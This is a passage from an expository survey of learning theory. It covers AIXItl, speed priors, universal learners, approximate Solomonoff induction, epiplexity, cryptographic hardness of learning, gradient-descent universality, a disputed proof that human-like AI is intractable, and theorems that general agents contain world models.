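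Hutter makes a similar point about AIXI, whose error bound shrinks if the agent receives useful background information in its first cycle. He describes training as a sequence of tasks from simple to complex. The reduction in search depends on that sequence, because if no easier task isolates the routine, the learner still has to search all 100 bits. Names also get longer as the library grows, and with a thousand routines each name takes about ten bits.

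### AIXItl

Levin search stops when a program passes a test, but an agent in an unknown environment has no test for whether an action is good. Hutter first considered limiting the length and running time of the programs in AIXI's mixture and then planning by brute force. In chess, such an agent would be guaranteed to beat only brute-force players with a similar time limit per move, and those players are very weak.

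Hutter's alternative, AIXItl, chooses among complete agents. It limits the length of each program to $l$, the program's steps per cycle to $t$, and the length of each proof to $l_P$. In every cycle, each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of its own future reward.

1. Before it acts, AIXItl generates every string of $l_P$ bits and checks whether the string is a valid proof that some program never overestimates its reward. The standard is AIXI's own expectation, averaged over all possible environments.
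2. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are no longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle it runs all of them for up to $t$ steps. If a program doesn't finish, its estimate counts as zero.
4. It takes the action with the highest estimate, receives an observation and a reward, and returns to step 3.

Without the proofs, a program could get its action chosen by printing a huge number as its estimate. Hutter proves that AIXItl's justified estimates are always at least as high as those of any single program within the three limits. Each cycle takes on the order of $2^l\,t$ steps. The set-up takes on the order of $l_P^2\,2^{l_P}$ steps, since there are $2^{l_P}$ strings and checking each one takes about $l_P^2$ steps.

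If $t$ is $10^6$ and the agent acts for 1,000 cycles, the budget allows programs of up to about 60 bits, ignoring constants. The set-up is more restrictive because proofs of 77 bits would use up the whole budget, and a proof about a program has to contain the program and is usually far longer than it. Hutter also mentions a design that removes the factor $2^l$, but it requires even more one-off computation.

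The guarantee also has gaps. A program may act well but have no short proof that its estimates are sound. AIXItl may also switch programs mid-task, and a chess program often can't continue another player's strategy. Hutter expects switching to matter less when the task divides into separate episodes, such as whole games.

A problem can require little data but a lot of computation, as one of Hutter's examples shows. A message encrypted with RSA, a standard public-key cipher, is easy for AIXI to read. The program that factors the public key and decrypts the message is short, so AIXI has very little to learn, but the program is extremely slow. AIXItl could in theory do the factoring during its set-up, though Hutter says no practical set-up time would be enough. To reduce the computation, he recommends giving a practical system special-purpose methods from the start, "probably many of them".

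### Speed priors

Solomonoff's prior gives a program the same weight whether it takes a second or a trillion years. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior" that gives slow programs less. Filan and colleagues analyse it alongside a variant of their own,

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\,\to\,x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},$$

where the sum covers all programs $p$ that print $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes to do so. Up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior is the same sum with $2^{-2\ell(p)}$ on top. Under the variant, all the strings that no program can print within $t$ steps have a combined probability of at most $1/t$.

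Both priors still predict well. Suppose a program that uses no randomness generates a sequence in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. With either prior, the number of errors then grows only with the logarithm of the length, whereas Solomonoff's predictor makes a bounded number. For sources with some randomness, Filan and colleagues prove a similar bound for their variant, provided a polynomial-time procedure can estimate the source's probabilities. They suspect that Schmidhuber's prior has no such bound.

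The better guarantee costs more to compute:

| Time needed, as the sequence grows | Any sequence | Sequence from a polynomial-time program |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's prior | Exponential | Polynomial |
| The variant $S_{Kt}$ | Doubly exponential | Exponential |

The "polynomial" entry omits a large constant factor. If the program has $\ell$ bits, the method in the proof takes about $2^{2\ell}$ times the program's running time. For 60 bits, the factor is about $10^{36}$. Levin search takes only $2^{\ell}$ times the running time, because it can stop as soon as it finds the program. The predictor has to keep running other programs until the remaining ones could no longer change the result, and Schmidhuber's prior may give the sequence a probability of only about $2^{-2\ell}$.

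No polynomial-time method can compute either prior for all sequences. Filan and colleagues prove this with Putnam's construction, in which each bit is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability. If the predictor ran in polynomial time, so would a program that generates this sequence. By the bound above, the predictor would then make few errors on the sequence, but it errs at every step.

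In 1989 Vladimir Vovk showed that a single polynomial-time predictor can work on every source within suitable limits set in advance. One limit is on the time it takes to compute a source's probabilities, and the other is on how much of the source's program that computation reads. The predictor may fail on a source that is only slightly slower than the time limit allows, so the choice of limits also determines how general the learner is.

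### A universal learner that needs too much data

*Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws* (Nakkiran, 2021) describes a learner that keeps the running time low but needs an enormous amount of data instead. The learner receives $n$ labelled examples and must produce a rule for labelling new ones. It takes the first $\log n$ programs from a list of all programs and treats each as a learning algorithm. It runs each one for at most $T(n)$ steps on 99% of the examples, measures the resulting rule's error on the other 1%, and keeps the best rule. Since $\log n$ is small, the whole procedure takes little longer than $T(n)$.

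Let $G(n)$ be the expected error of any rival algorithm that runs within $T(n)$ steps. For large enough $n$, the universal learner's expected error satisfies

$$G^*(n)\le G(0.99\,n)+15\sqrt{\frac{\log\log n}{n}}.$$

This holds for every competing algorithm at once, including those nobody has invented yet. One algorithm Nakkiran mentions is a program that contains the exact trained weights of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and adjusts them on the new examples.

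The condition "for large enough $n$" can require an infeasible number of examples. The learner tries the program at position $k$ only when $n$ exceeds about $e^k$. With $10^{13}$ examples, it tries between 30 and 43 programs, depending on the base of the logarithm, and these are only about five bits long. A typical 100-bit program is near position $2^{100}$, so the learner would need about $e^{10^{30}}$ examples to try it.

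The learner needs this much data only because it tries so few programs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, implies that 10,000 held-out examples would be enough to measure the errors of $2^{69}$ programs, all to within about five percentage points, but running that many programs would take too much computation.

Nakkiran's result is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. For any number of examples, the learner does badly on some distribution of data. But if we fix the distribution and the rival learner first, the universal learner catches up once it has enough examples. Nakkiran concludes that optimal rates in the limit are easy to get, and asks how else researchers should measure progress in learning algorithms.

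### What survives approximation

A neural network might come close to Solomonoff's predictor without enumerating programs, by training on the output of random programs, as in experiments described later. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce log loss, and if the training sequences come from a mixture of sources, the predictor with the lowest expected loss is the Bayesian mixture of those sources. Li and Teng (2026) ask in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* how much of Solomonoff's guarantee holds for a predictor that is only close to his.

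They measure closeness by $\eta$, the extra log loss in bits that the predictor $\rho$ expects to suffer over a whole sequence, compared with the mixture $\xi$, when $\xi$ generates the data. They then consider one environment $\mu$ to which the mixture gives weight $w$, and add up the squared gaps between true and predicted probabilities over all time. They prove that the expected total is at most

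$$\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\Big(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\Big).$$

For an environment of complexity $K$ in the universal mixture, the first term is $K$, up to a constant, and the second is of order $\eta\,2^K$. With $K=20$ and $\eta=0.001$, the second term is about 1,000, ignoring constants. However, the average excess error across environments, weighted as in the mixture, is at most $\eta\ln 2$, or 0.0007 for the same $\eta$.

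Li and Teng's proof that the large term is unavoidable shows how both figures can be true. Suppose an environment always produces the same sequence, and the mixture gives the beginning of that sequence a probability of $2^{-20}$. An altered predictor treats the next 1,048 bits after this beginning as coin flips. Each altered prediction adds at most one bit of log loss, but sequences drawn from the mixture begin this way only about once in a million runs, so the average increase is at most $1{,}048\times2^{-20}$, or just under 0.001. In this environment, however, the predictor makes all 1,048 altered predictions, and each adds ½ to the squared error, for a total of 524. If the environment's weight is also $2^{-20}$, the exact mixture's total there is at most about 14, and the altered predictor's error of 524 adds only 0.0005 to the weighted average.

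For the universal mixture, Li and Teng prove that infinitely many environments allow an error of this order. At $K=100$, keeping $\eta\,2^K$ at 1 would require an $\eta$ of about $10^{-30}$. This worst case shows that a low average loss doesn't rule out such failures, but a real network might spread its errors more evenly.

The theorems also assume that the predictor is close to the mixture, but they don't show how to achieve this or how much computation it would take. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, notes that no single computable predictor keeps $\eta$ bounded as sequences grow without limit, so for real machines the results can apply only up to a fixed length. Li and Teng say they used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, then checked and revised them.

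#### When the tasks change

A learner seldom meets tasks in the same proportions as in training. Li and Teng consider new proportions in which no environment is more than $C$ times as common as before. Compared with a mixture built for the new proportions, the average excess error is at most

$$\ln 2\,\big(\sqrt{\log_2 C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\big)^2,$$

which is of order $\log C+C\eta$. Suppose that a family of tasks makes up one millionth of the training data, and that the learner then faces only this family. With $\eta=0.001$, the bound is about 900. If the developer raises the family's share to 1% and trains the network to the same $\eta$, the bound falls to about 6. What counts is the share of the whole family, and each task in it can still be very rare.

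This gives developers a reason to add data on important but rare kinds of task. The same calculation applies to fine-tuning, which trains a finished network further on new tasks. Mixing in some of the old data keeps a guarantee for the old tasks, but giving one set of tasks a larger share of the data weakens the guarantee for the other.

Approximation also makes the choice of reference machine more important. If two machines' measures of complexity differ by at most $c$ bits, training with one and testing with the other adds an error of order $c+4^c\eta$, compared with only order $c$ for the exact mixture. When $c=10$ and $\eta=0.001$, the $4^c\eta$ term is about 1,000.

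#### When the learner acts

An agent's actions determine what it has to predict next. Suwandi extends Li and Teng's analysis to agents that plan with a learned world model, which predicts how the environment responds to actions. The extension adds $\kappa$, the largest factor by which the agent visits any situation more often than the policy that gathered the training data did. Suwandi proves that the excess prediction error can be of order $\kappa\,\eta\,2^K$ in infinitely many computable environments. If the training policy took the relevant action once in 100 episodes and the agent always takes it, $\kappa$ is 100, and the earlier figure of 1,000 becomes 100,000.

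The two factors don't always multiply. A rare environment contributes the factor $2^K$ only if the agent's observations reveal it before the predictions that count. If all environments look alike until then, only $\kappa\eta$ remains, which is 0.1 in this example.

Good predictions in training don't ensure good decisions either. In one of Suwandi's examples, a safe action earns a reward half the time and an exploratory one earns it 90% of the time. The training data contain only the safe action. The model has zero training error, but it wrongly gives the exploratory action a 10% chance of earning the reward. The agent therefore always chooses the safe action, and its expected reward is 0.4 lower than it could be.

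Suwandi also bounds the error in the model's estimate of a plan's value when total rewards lie between 0 and 1. The error is at most $\delta+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}$, where $\delta$ is the chance that the agent enters a situation it reaches more than $c$ times as often as training did. With $c=100$ and $\eta=0.001$, the second term is 0.19, so the guarantee about plans is fairly weak even when the model's average error is very small.

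### What a limited learner can extract from data

Kolmogorov complexity takes no account of how long the shortest program runs. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure for learners with limited computation. Let $X$ be a random dataset. Among all programs $P$ that can both generate data and calculate their probabilities within $T$ steps, choose the one that minimises

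$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2\tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big].$$

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is its expected log loss on the data. The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure a learner with this budget can find. Its loss is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that learner. A repeating pattern is low in both, while coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity.

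The measure differs from Kolmogorov complexity most clearly on pseudorandom numbers. A generator might expand a 128-bit secret key into a million bits that pass every practical test of randomness. The output's Kolmogorov complexity is at most 128 bits plus the length of the generator. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for any polynomial-time learner, the output of a secure generator has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.

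Finzi and colleagues also trained language models on cellular automata in which a row of cells changes step by step, and each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits are enough to specify any of the 256 possible rules. Each network was given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the network soon predicted perfectly, and entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30 it made no progress, and the data had maximal entropy but no epiplexity. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally simple for Solomonoff's predictor, but they differed greatly for a learner with a fixed amount of computation.

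Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the network's loss during training. Encoding an example takes some number of bits when it first appears in training, and fewer once training is over. The sum of these differences over all examples is a rough estimate of how much information the weights have absorbed. For instance, if the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the average difference from the final loss is 1 bit, and the estimate is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. This shortcut isn't rigorous. A second method reconstructs the network from the differences between a teacher network and a student, and takes two to ten times as long. The shortcut's estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets similarly.

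Even the order of the data can matter. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games, with either the moves or the final position first. Working out the moves from the position takes inference, whereas the reverse is routine. Entropy and epiplexity were both higher with the position first, except at small compute budgets, where the two orders gave similar results. Kolmogorov complexity, by contrast, is the same in either order, up to a small term.

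A learner with limited computation may therefore need a much longer program than the shortest one that fits. Finzi and colleagues give the example of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The rules and the training procedure are short, and would be enough to play well with unlimited computation. The trained network stores megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces, which it can use quickly. Levin search would need about $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ steps to reach a program of one megabyte. Training reached a program of that size by improving the weights a little at a time, but unlike Levin search, it isn't guaranteed to find a solution if one exists.

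The proven bounds on epiplexity are still much weaker than experiments suggest. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Finzi and colleagues prove that some data have epiplexity that grows at least logarithmically with the size of the data, while estimates for some natural data grow much faster, as a power of the size. They also caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a network extracts, not whether that structure is useful for another task.

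## What no efficient learner can learn

Computer scientists call a learner efficient if it runs in polynomial time. If standard cryptography is secure, every efficient learner, whatever its design, must fail on some functions that have short descriptions and take little time to compute. Trying every program could learn these functions, but it takes exponential time.

### Limits from cryptography

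*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) uses a definition of learning that Valiant introduced in 1984. The target function belongs to a known class, and the learner receives inputs drawn at random from some distribution, with their correct labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must produce a rule that mislabels less than a fraction $\epsilon$ of new inputs from the same distribution. A class is efficiently learnable if one algorithm can do this for every function in the class and every distribution, in time polynomial in the input length, $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

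One such class is small circuits. A circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and it is small if its number of gates is polynomial in the number of input bits. Every polynomial-time program has an equivalent small circuit for each input length, so a learner for this class could learn anything such a program computes.

No efficient learner can learn pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function combines an input with a secret key of, say, 128 random bits and quickly returns a single bit. As with the pseudorandom generators described earlier, no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from coin flips without the key. But an efficient learner would provide such a test. We could train it on some labelled inputs and check its rule on new ones. If the labels were coin flips, the rule would be right about half the time, so a clearly better score would show that the labels came from the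 function. Oded Goldreich and colleagues proved in 1986 that if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, then no efficient algorithm learns all circuits up to some polynomial size.

As with Hutter's encrypted message, the learner has enough data but not enough computation. Each label rules out about half of the remaining keys, so a few more than 128 examples usually leave only the right one. But trying all $2^{128}$ keys at one operation each would take about 340 billion times a budget of $10^{27}$ operations.

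Kearns and Valiant extend the result to much simpler classes by treating an eavesdropper as a learner. In a toy version of the RSA cipher, Alice publishes the number 33 and the exponent 3. To send her the number 4, Bob computes $4^3=64$ and sends the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. Eve, the eavesdropper, can encrypt any numbers she likes, so she can make as many examples of decryption as she wants: 8 gives 2, 27 gives 3 and 31 gives 4. Alice knows that $33=3\times11$, which lets her work out that she can decrypt a message by raising it to the seventh power and taking the remainder after division by 33. When the public number is hundreds of digits long, Eve can't find its factors. If she could learn the decryption function from her examples, she would have broken the cipher.

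By refining such functions, Kearns and Valiant prove that an efficient learner for any of three classes would break RSA:

- Boolean formulae, which combine true-or-false variables with AND, OR and NOT.
- Finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states.
- Threshold circuits of constant depth, a simplified form of neural network.

The result holds even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing, and however it writes down its rule. Many hardness results are weaker because they apply only when the rule must take a particular form. For example, learning an OR of two AND terms is NP-hard if the answer must have the same form, but an efficient algorithm can do it if the answer may take another form. Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, prove under similar assumptions that Boolean formulae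 and several other classes remain hard to learn even if the learner can ask for the label of any input it chooses.

All these results are conditional, since nobody has proved that factoring is hard. A large quantum computer could factor quickly, but the result about small circuits would still hold as long as some one-way function exists.

### Parity and the Gaussian kernel

A particular learner may also fail on functions that other efficient learners can learn easily. For example, support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel have trouble with parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2005) proves that such a machine needs at least $2^{d-1}$ support vectors to label all $2^d$ strings of $d$ bits correctly. For 20 bits that is 524,288, half of all the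 strings. Since each support vector is a training example, the machine must be trained on at least half the strings before it can label all of them correctly.

The proof first leaves out the offset $b$ and labels even strings +1 and odd strings −1. Bengio and colleagues show by induction on $d$ that every string then needs a non-zero weight with the same sign as its label. Take an even string that ends in 0, with weight $\alpha_0$, and its odd twin that ends in 1, with weight $\alpha_1$. For inputs ending in 0, the twin's similarity is smaller than the even string's by a fixed factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1. On those inputs, the machine is equivalent to one for $d-1$ bits in which the pair has a single weight, $\alpha_0+\gamma\alpha_1$. The result for $d-1$ bits therefore gives

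$$\alpha_0+\gamma\alpha_1>0,\qquad \alpha_1+\gamma\alpha_0<0,$$

where the second inequality comes from the inputs ending in 1. Both can hold only if $\alpha_0$ is positive and $\alpha_1$ is negative.

Restoring the offset can reduce the number of support vectors by at most half. On these strings, adding a constant to the machine's output has the same effect as adding the same amount to every weight. If an even string and an odd string both started with zero weight, they would end up with equal weights, but their weights must have opposite signs. So the strings with zero weight must all have the same parity, and all $2^{d-1}$ strings of the opposite parity need non-zero weights.

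Another method, Gaussian elimination, can learn parity in polynomial time from very few examples, even if only an unknown subset of the bits counts. It combines two strings by writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they agree. Combining their labels in the same way, with even as 0 and odd as 1, gives the label of the new string. For strings of 20 bits, a learner can label any string once it has 20 labeled strings from which it can build all the others. About 22 random examples are usually enough.

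The theorem applies only if all the Gaussians have the same width and are centred on the strings themselves, and the machine labels every string correctly. If the centres can be anywhere, $d+1$ Gaussians are enough. Using 524,288 examples would also be feasible today. At one operation per support vector, the bound exceeds the feasible amount of computation only for strings of about 91 bits or more.

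Bengio and colleagues derive a related result for continuous inputs from an earlier theorem. If a function changes sign $2k$ times along some straight line, a Gaussian machine needs at least $k$ support vectors to reproduce it. A sine wave with 500 full cycles therefore takes about 500 support vectors, although a short program can describe it.

### The tasks that intelligence needs

Results of this kind imply that no learner can be completely general, so *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) proposes aiming at the "AI-set", the set of all tasks that an intelligent agent should be able to learn. It includes perception and control, which most animals manage easily, as well as language, planning and reasoning.

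"Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI" (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) describes three strategies for building learners that can handle the AI-set, the tasks required for intelligent behavior. "Defeatism" means hand-designing a representation or kernel for each task, which often works quickly but would take enormous labor to extend to the whole AI-set. "Denial" is the belief that a Gaussian kernel is general enough because it can approximate any function, which ignores how many examples it may need. The paper argues for "optimism", the search for learners that cover as much of the AI-set as possible with as little hand-built knowledge per task as possible.

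This strategy depends on what Bengio and LeCun call broad priors. A broad prior gives moderately high probability to many functions that reflect the general structure of the world, while a strong prior gives high probability to a very small set of functions, usually for one task. Their main example of a broad prior is the assumption that useful functions are built up in layers, with simple concepts combining into more abstract ones. They observe that people learn the simple concepts first, which would be unnecessary if concepts didn't depend on each other.

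A deep network, which has many layers, suits this assumption because it can reuse intermediate results. A chain of 19 XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, computes the parity of 20 bits. A circuit with one layer of AND gates feeding an OR gate needs 524,288 AND gates to compute the same function. Bengio and LeCun argue that most functions a deep network can represent compactly would require a very large shallow network. However, deep networks are harder to train, because adjusting them step by step to reduce their error may not lead to the lowest possible error.

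Bengio and LeCun also need the AI-set to have a description short enough for someone to build in. Their evidence is an earlier example about the optic nerve. They write that if all ways of connecting its fibres to the brain were equally likely, the genome would not have enough bits to specify the right one. This arithmetic seems to be wrong, because an arbitrary ordering of a million fibres takes about 18.5 million bits and the human genome holds about six billion. But the actual wiring keeps neighbouring fibres together, and chemical gradients can specify that with far fewer bits. Bengio and LeCun suggest that good priors are simple because the brain is part of the same physical world that it has to model. They present this as a reason for hope, and one nerve is weak evidence about language or reasoning.

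### What gradient descent can imitate

Deep networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. In principle, gradient descent can learn anything an efficient learner can. Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that if some polynomial-time algorithm can learn a family of tasks from a polynomial number of examples, then a network of polynomial size, trained on one example at a time, can reach nearly the same accuracy. The network's starting weights depend on the family of tasks but not on the particular function to be learned.

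To prove this, they build a computer out of the network. Most of it is a fixed circuit that computes the imitated algorithm's next step. Each unit's output stops changing once its total input goes beyond ±1.5. The starting weights keep all the circuit's units in this flat region, where the gradient is zero, so training never alters the circuit. The rest of the network is memory, which stores each bit as the sign of a weight. When the network gives a wrong answer, the training step is exactly large enough to reverse the signs that the circuit has selected.

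A correct output produces no gradient, so the network can't store the example. Abbe and Sandon solve this by having the network guess the label at random and output the opposite of its guess. If the guess is right, the output is wrong, and the training step stores the example. Otherwise the example is lost, so the network needs about twice as many examples as the original algorithm. To learn a parity of 20 bits by Gaussian elimination, it needs about 40 examples, 420 bits of memory for the ones it stores, and a few more bits to count them.

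Abbe and Sandon build the learning algorithm into the network's starting weights and use gradient descent only to write to memory. They acknowledge that there may be no obvious practical reason to replace a learning algorithm with such a network. For any fixed power $c$, they can also build a single network for all tasks that are learnable with at most $n^c$ examples and $n^c$ steps per example, where $n$ is the input length. A polynomial bound still allows huge constants, like those of the universal learners described earlier. But the theorem does rule out a proof that gradient descent on neural networks is too weak for some efficiently learnable task, unless the proof adds conditions on how the network is initialized or trained.

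Abbe and Sandon give such a proof for training that averages the gradient over all possible inputs. Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown subset of $n$ bits. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so no fixed function resembles more than a few of them. The average gradient is therefore almost the same whichever parity is the target, and a tiny amount of noise hides the difference. With noise of variance as low as $2^{-n/10}$ and fewer than $2^{n/10}$ steps, a polynomial-size network fails to learn the parity for all large enough $n$. The forum post *The subset parity learning problem* compares this to searching with a box that displays "warmer" or "colder" at each press, but gives the true answer only about once in $10^{30}$ presses and a random one otherwise.

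Real training falls between these two cases, because each step averages over a batch of examples. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that what gradient descent can learn depends on the batch size $b$ and the rounding unit $\rho$ for gradients between −1 and 1. If $b\rho<1/8$, gradient descent on a suitable network can still imitate any learner. For a batch of a million examples, this takes about 23 bits of precision. If $b$ is much larger than $\log(n)/\rho^2$, gradient descent can do no more than a learner that receives only approximate averages over the data, and such a learner can't learn parities efficiently. Abbe and colleagues note that engineers often train deep networks with only a few bits of precision.

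Ordinary networks also start from random weights. Abbe and Sandon show that, when training uses averaged gradients with noise, a random start doesn't enable the network to learn a typical parity, because random weights are no more likely to suit one subset of the bits than another of the same size. Parities of a small, fixed number of bits remain learnable.

### The claim that human-like AI is intractable

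In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove a much stronger limit. They argue that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and conclude that any systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw samples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, each of which pairs a situation $s$ with a human behaviour. Her task is to find a program $A$ with a description of at most $K$ bits such that

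$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n).$$

$B$ is the set of possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that fit situation $s$. If 5 of 100 behaviours fit, a random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and the program only has to beat that by some margin $\epsilon(n)$. The margin can shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. Dr. Ingenia's method can also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They argue that if even this modest goal is intractable, building a real human-like system must be at least as hard.

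Their proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable. Given random pairs of an input $x$ and a one-bit label $y$, the task is to decide whether some efficient program of at most $k$ bits always predicts $y$ from $x$, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The argument has three steps.

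1. Assume that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, with each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as a behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on new pairs. If it does better than chance, a perfect program exists, and if not, none does.

A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore solve an intractable problem, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that there is no such method.

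Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the error is in the second step. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to pairs that may be unrelated to human behaviour. The informal argument uses $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of human situations and behaviours, while the formal proof uses it for any distribution that a polynomial-time program can sample. If $\mathcal{D}$ can be any such distribution, the theorem holds but only restates the known fact that some efficiently computable functions are not efficiently learnable. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the human distribution, van Rooij and colleagues have not connected it to Perfect-vs-Chance.

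Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof still works, so it would make ImageNet unlearnable, yet neural networks learned to classify its images in 2012. It would even rule out learning whether the average brightness of an image is below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255. Similarly, deciding whether a logical formula can be true is NP-complete in general, but formulas made only of two-variable clauses are easy to decide, so the general result doesn't show that any given formula is hard.

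Van Rooij and colleagues think it matters that the proof covers only distributions a polynomial-time program can sample. Guerzhoy answers that this condition allows far too many distributions. For example, it allows one in which the "behaviour" is a cryptographic scrambling of the situation, or a string of symbols that no person would produce.

The claim that Dr. Ingenia's problem sets a lower bound on the real one fails for the same reason. Her conditions are easier than real ones in some respects, but her method must work on any distribution, which makes her problem harder. In 2024, Neerlandistiek, an online journal of Dutch language and literature, reported on a talk by van Rooij and described the theorem more cautiously, as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers do make such assumptions. For example, convolutional networks suit natural images because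 they apply the same small filters across the whole picture.

Guerzhoy's objection shows that the published proof fails. To repair it, someone would have to define human behaviour precisely enough to prove theorems about it, and show that hard problems can be encoded as predictions of that behaviour. The proof would also have to cover learners whose biases suit human behaviour, even if nobody yet knows what those biases are. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is tractable. A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of computational limit they invoke, and uses the van Rooij proof as an example of how stating a claim formally can expose a flaw.

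### Hard functions in human life

Some human behaviour involves functions that no efficient learner could learn from examples, such as encrypting messages, which people usually do by computer but sometimes with pen and paper. Guerzhoy considers whether this could repair the intractability proof. If people could carry out any algorithm, a record of their inputs and outputs would contain unlearnable parts. But human working memory is small, so people write down intermediate steps, and a learner that is given those steps may have a much easier task. Most of the algorithms people carry out may also be known ones, whose code a learner could find in its data. A record could leave out both the steps and the encryption key, but then no person could learn the function from it either.

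A human-level learner, as defined here, only has to match an educated adult. An adult who learns a cipher gets the procedure and the key from someone else, and doesn't infer them from a million encrypted messages. The cryptographic limits therefore don't rule out human-level learning. Bengio and LeCun go further and take the brain as proof that the AI-set is learnable. If a computer can efficiently simulate what the brain does, some efficient learner for human tasks must exist. Even then, we wouldn't know how to find it or how much of it evolution had to supply in advance.

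An efficient learner can still be infeasible to run. A method that takes $n^{10}$ steps counts as efficient because it runs in polynomial time, but with 1,000 inputs it needs $10^{30}$ operations, a thousand times the feasible budget. An exponential method can be feasible if the problem is small enough, such as learning the parity of 20 bits.

The cryptographic results show that a short description and a fast program are not enough to make a function learnable. A pseudorandom function has both, yet it is hard to learn for almost every key. So if human tasks are learnable with a feasible amount of computation, their simplicity can't be the whole explanation. Another likely reason is that most human tasks reward partly correct answers, a condition that genetic programming also needs. For example, someone who knows half the grammar of a language can predict its sentences better than someone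 who knows none, whereas guessing half the bits of a well-designed cipher's key correctly decrypts messages no better than a random guess.

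## What theorems say a general agent must contain

The results so far limit what a learner can achieve. Other work starts from an agent that already handles many tasks and derives what it must know. Much of this work asks whether such an agent needs a world model to predict the results of its actions. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it doesn't, because an agent can keep consulting the world itself. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an agent does need one, at least in the sense that its choices contain all the information in such a model.

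In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a similar-sounding theorem, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". But the regulator in their proof can be a constant rule that takes the same action in every state, which Richens and colleagues don't accept as a model.

### The world-model theorem

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. This last condition rules out irreversible mistakes, such as the trap that can keep AIXI from exploring. A world model is a set of estimates of the probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, with a known limit on their error.

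A goal requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions, either now, in the next step or eventually. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the sequence. It can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of depth up to $n$, it must satisfy

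$$P(\text{success})\ge(1-\delta)\,P(\text{success of the best possible agent}),$$

where $\delta$ is its failure rate relative to the best agent. If the best agent succeeds 60% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time.

To see how choices reveal a probability, suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a gate with probability $p$, after which the gate closes again. The robot has trained there, and we want to find $p$ from its choices alone. We give it a goal with two alternatives. It can step left and then have the gate open at most $k$ times in 10 pulls, or step right and then have the gate open more than $k$ times. The robot can't influence how often the gate opens, so only its first step matters. If $p$ is 0.7, the chances are:

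| $k$ | At most $k$ openings | More than $k$ openings | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

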